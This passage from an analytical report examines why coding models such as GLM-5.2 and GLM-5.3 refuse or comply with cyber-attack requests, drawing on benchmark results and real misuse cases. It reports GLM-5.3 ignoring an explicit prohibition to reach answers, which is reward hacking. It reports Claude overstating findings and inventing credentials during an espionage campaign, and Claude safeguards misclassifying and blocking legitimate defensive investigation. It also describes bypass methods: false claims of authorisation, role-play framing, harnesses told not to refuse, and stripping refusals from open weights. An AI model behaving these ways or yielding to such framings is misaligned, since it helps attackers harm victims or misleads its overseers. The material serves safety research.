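| GLM-5.3 | Sets of harmful requests | Direct request | Harmful | Refused over 90% on at least two of three sets |
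| GLM-5.3 | Malicious request presented as an authorised exercise | Not specified | Authorised | Engaged 64% of the time |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | Harness | Not published | Refused none |

CAISI found both high refusal and zero refusal in the same release of GLM-5.2, so a change between versions cannot explain the contrast. Other testers then found the same pattern in GLM-5.3.

The harness is a more plausible cause, because both models refused direct requests but accepted every task in a harness. Yet in Guo and colleagues' comparison, adding a harness lowered most models' refusal rates by only a few percentage points. The effect on GLM could be larger, but nobody has tested that directly.

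The stated purpose probably matters more. GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's direct malicious request but engaged with it 64% of the time when the researchers presented it as an authorised exercise. The underlying task was apparently the same, so the change must have come largely from the wording. The prompt may have contained more than a claim of permission, though, since Tom's Hardware describes it as a deceptive role-play. "Engaged" may also include answers that fell short of full help.

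Prompt wording may not fully explain the difference in refusal rates. GLM-5.3 still declined about a third of the time after being told the exercise was authorised, but it refused none of Irregular's scenarios. The harness could explain the remaining difference, or Irregular's tasks may have looked more like genuine exercises. A tester could check this by giving GLM-5.3 the same exploit tasks in chat and in a harness, with a malicious purpose in half the prompts and an authorised one in the other half.

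Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks while allowing authorised security testing. OpenAI has a similar policy for dual-use requests.

GLM usually refuses when a user states malicious intent, but it will do similar technical work for a user who doesn't. This fits Linder and colleagues' criticism of relying on a request's stated purpose.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. Z.ai cannot enforce such a restriction on downloaded copies.

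### A bare model against a guarded service

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), states that attackers can use simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that none of these methods worked on safeguarded Claude models. The 100% result comes from an altered copy of GLM-5.3. The highest figure for the model as Z.ai released it was 92%. Anyone who has an open-weight model's parameters can remove its refusals, and when Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another.

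Claude's safeguards can include separate programs that screen requests and answers, while GLM-5.3 had only its trained refusals, so comparing the two does not isolate what each model learned in training. CAISI's safeguard tests have the same imbalance by design. CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, including any cyber filters, and the Chinese models without added protection, as someone hosting them privately would run them.

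This method is sensible for estimating what an attacker could get from each product, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether agentic training weakened a model's own refusals.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to closed models. Tom's Hardware suggests, in what it calls speculation, that developers like Anthropic may dislike losing customers to cheaper open-weight rivals. CAISI sells no models, and it had already found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request was framed as openly malicious. This makes the main pattern more credible than if only Anthropic had reported it, but the 64% figure has no such independent support.

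Frequent refusals don't prove better judgement either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on Claude models then blocked Hugging Face's reverse engineering work because they misclassified it as an attack. The company turned to open-weight models to help investigate. The Claude refusals that interrupted SaferAI's benchmark might also have stopped a defender doing legitimate work.

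### Two GLM models from one base

According to eWeek, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the large difference in their skill would come from later training. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios, while GLM-5.2 completed none. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 complete exploits for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. Kumari reports that CAISI, in its own September 2026 assessment, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and placed it about four months behind the American frontier.

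Despite this gain, GLM-5.3 still refused most openly harmful requests. This contradicts a strong version of the erosion hypothesis, which predicts that the later training would wipe out refusals. A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because CAISI and Anthropic used different prompts for the two models. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to GLM-5.3 against malicious requests, and these could have replaced refusals that the other training removed.

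Irregular did find one behaviour that training on outcomes might produce. It planted security flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, but explicitly prohibited the model from writing out code it remembered. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach the right answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that matters to the task. It warns that rewarding such answers during training could reinforce the rule-breaking.

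A model that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task might also carry out tasks it should refuse, but the test did not show this, because the banned shortcut was harmless in itself. Irregular also did not trace the rule-breaking to a training stage. Testing GLM-5.2 under the same prohibition would show whether it increased during the training that made GLM-5.3 better at attacks.

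## Recorded misuse of coding models

Spies and criminals have used coding models in real attacks, and investigators have published accounts of some of these attacks. Few accounts both name the model and describe what the attackers asked it to do, and fewer still mention refusals. In the accounts, the models mostly helped attackers break into networks, and they wrote or reworked malware in only a few cases.

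### LAMEHUG

In July 2025, attackers posing as ministry officials emailed Ukrainian government bodies from compromised accounts. The attachment contained a program that stole information. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, called it LAMEHUG and described it in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

While running, the LAMEHUG malware sent requests to a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through Hugging Face's hosting service. According to CERT-UA's alert, as quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the model turned text descriptions into commands. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes these as one-line Windows commands for collecting system information and documents. The malware already existed, and the model supplied only a few of its actions.

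An administrator might ask for the same commands. Unless the prompts mentioned theft, they gave no sign that a stranger would receive the files, and even a model that often refuses harmful requests would probably have answered. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B refuses some openly harmful requests, including almost half of those from HarmBench in IQuest's tests. Its help to LAMEHUG is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a request for a keylogger. It is also unknown whether the model ever refused one of LAMEHUG's requests, which would have left the program without a command to run.

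The Hacker News (2025) reports that CERT-UA linked the attack with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, points out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution, which leaves doubt about who sent the emails but not about which model responded.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, writing exploit code and sorting stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

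The campaign as a whole was plainly harmful, but the operators claimed to be doing defensive security testing and gave Claude small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic writes that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part, which suggests that Claude would have refused an undisguised request. But Anthropic describes no refusals in the report and doesn't say how many attempts the operators needed.

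In the GTG-1002 campaign, a false claim of permission worked on Claude, but the simple methods that Fasano and colleagues tried on safeguarded Claude models a year later did not. Anthropic says it improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude also failed its operators through errors unrelated to caution or refusal. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

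The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and used little custom malware, so the campaign is better evidence about intrusion tasks than about malware requests. Anthropic could see the requests directly, so its account of Claude's role is well informed, though outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic seems less sure who was responsible. The 2025 report calls the group Chinese state-sponsored, while a September 2026 report refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

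### DeepSeek in an open-source harness

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described attacks by a Chinese-speaking person who ran a DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent. The agent had accidentally exposed its operator's files to the internet, including logs of its work. Unit 42 found that DeepSeek had searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploit code and tried to break in. The investigators recovered no further instructions for these steps.

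All of DeepSeek's autonomous attempts in the recorded session failed because of how the targets were configured. The operator's confirmed break-ins were manual. DeepSeek would therefore score zero on attack success, even though it spent the session trying to attack strangers' systems.

The harness also had an add-on for bypassing a model's refusals. Unit 42 lists it as available but does not establish whether the operator used it, so the case doesn't show how DeepSeek would have answered a plain request.

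This investigation also produced one of the few recorded refusals. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that its systems had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. OpenAI didn't specify whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the requests. Unit 42 could not check this in the attacker's records, because the exposed server held no chat logs from OpenAI's coding tool.

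Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model. The OpenAI refusals support this, but the rest of the evidence is weak. The recovered Claude Code history contained only connection tests and setup, so Claude had nothing to refuse. The attacker also set up Qwen, GLM and Kimi models but hardly used them, and could just as well have preferred DeepSeek because of its price or because it was familiar.

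Cost seems to matter to other attackers. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told reporters that Chinese state-linked groups favoured DeepSeek because it was capable and cheap and had weak safeguards against cyber misuse. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by then and believed that the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Kimi K3's absence from the record is therefore not evidence that it refuses more often. TeamT5 also could not always identify which model a group had used.

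CrowdStrike, another security company, also could not identify one of the models used by a Chinese-linked group that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and that the unidentified model was also commercial.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 in Cairn

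The most informative case about refusals involves Cairn, an open-source harness that gives a model a goal and lets it choose one action after another. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports Unit 42's investigation of attackers who used a modified copy.

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes 25 operations that attackers ran against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access to systems or data at 10 of the organisations. GLM-5.2 ran 13 of the operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash ran eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran four. The models did most of the work, often after the attackers had typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal.

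Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused the attackers' requests. Cairn's standard instructions tell the model not to refuse, and the attackers left their real purpose out of the prompt and falsely claimed that their targets had authorised the work. GLM-5.2 complied with requests to attack real victims, as it had with CAISI's exploit tasks.

The case doesn't show how much the false claims contributed, because no record exists of the same operations without them. GLM-5.2 might have complied if given the goal alone. The 13 operations are also too few to rule out occasional refusals, and the attackers could keep adjusting their instructions until the model cooperated.

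Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the operations were intelligence gathering linked to China. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the researchers could not match every operation to a specific target. The attackers appear to have chosen between the two DeepSeek models by skill, since they switched to Pro when Flash failed to get into a system.

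### Cases closer to a malware request

Other cases are closer to a malware request, but the reports on them include less detail about the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Someone with so little skill would have depended heavily on a model complying with requests to write the code.

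Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used Claude to rework its malware whenever security products detected it. Such work is much harder to mistake for routine administration than LAMEHUG's requests, though authorised testers sometimes do something similar. Anthropic's account of the group does not quote the prompts or mention any refusals, so it is unclear what information Claude had about the purpose. Anthropic considers its identification of the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.

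Amazon investigated a Russian-speaking criminal who compromised more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 with help from at least two commercial AI services. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker once gave a model a complete map of a victim's internal network, with working credentials, and asked for a plan to compromise more of its systems. A penetration tester might send almost the same text, so the request looks malicious only to someone who knows that the network belonged to a victim. Amazon doesn't quote the prompt or report the model's answer. It also doesn't name the models, so the case isn't evidence for or against any particular one.

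### What case reports leave out

These cases show that coding models have given real attackers useful help. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them, because the numbers of refused requests and unnoticed attacks are unknown. Suppose a popular model receives 100,000 harmful requests and complies with 1% of them, while a rarely used model receives 1,000 and complies with half. The popular model has helped 1,000 times and the other 500 times, so the popular model could appear in twice as many case reports even though it refuses a much larger share of requests.

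Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That figure describes what banned users did. To calculate a compliance rate, Anthropic would have to count every malware request Claude received, including those from people it never caught.

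Case reports also over-represent closed models, because their developers can see how people use them. Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer can't see what they do, and investigators usually have to wait for the attackers to make a mistake. Unit 42 learned about the Hermes Agent attacks because the agent exposed its operator's files. Amazon found another group's copy of Cairn running on the open internet with no login, and Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. The known cases of open-weight misuse therefore probably over-represent careless attackers.

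Whether anyone other than the attacker can see the requests depends on who hosts the model as well as on its licence. The attacker in the Hermes Agent case used DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have seen the requests, and LAMEHUG's requests went through Hugging Face. If an attacker privately hosts a copy of a model altered to remove its refusals, investigators who find only the model's name in a log might wrongly conclude that the original complied.

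Investigators also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. None of the report's cyber cases involves the company's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may be true, but most criminals never had the chance to try Mythos Preview because Anthropic had released it only to selected defenders. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise striking attacks, and Unit 42's report on the Hermes Agent case lists Palo Alto Networks products that protect against such attacks.

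None of these cases shows which stage of training made a model willing to help. Attackers use finished models and choose their own prompts, and there is no record of the same requests being made to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 doesn't specify which Claude model was running inside Claude Code. LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder, from the generation before Qwen3-Coder and its large-scale agentic reinforcement learning, so that training cannot be why the model complied.
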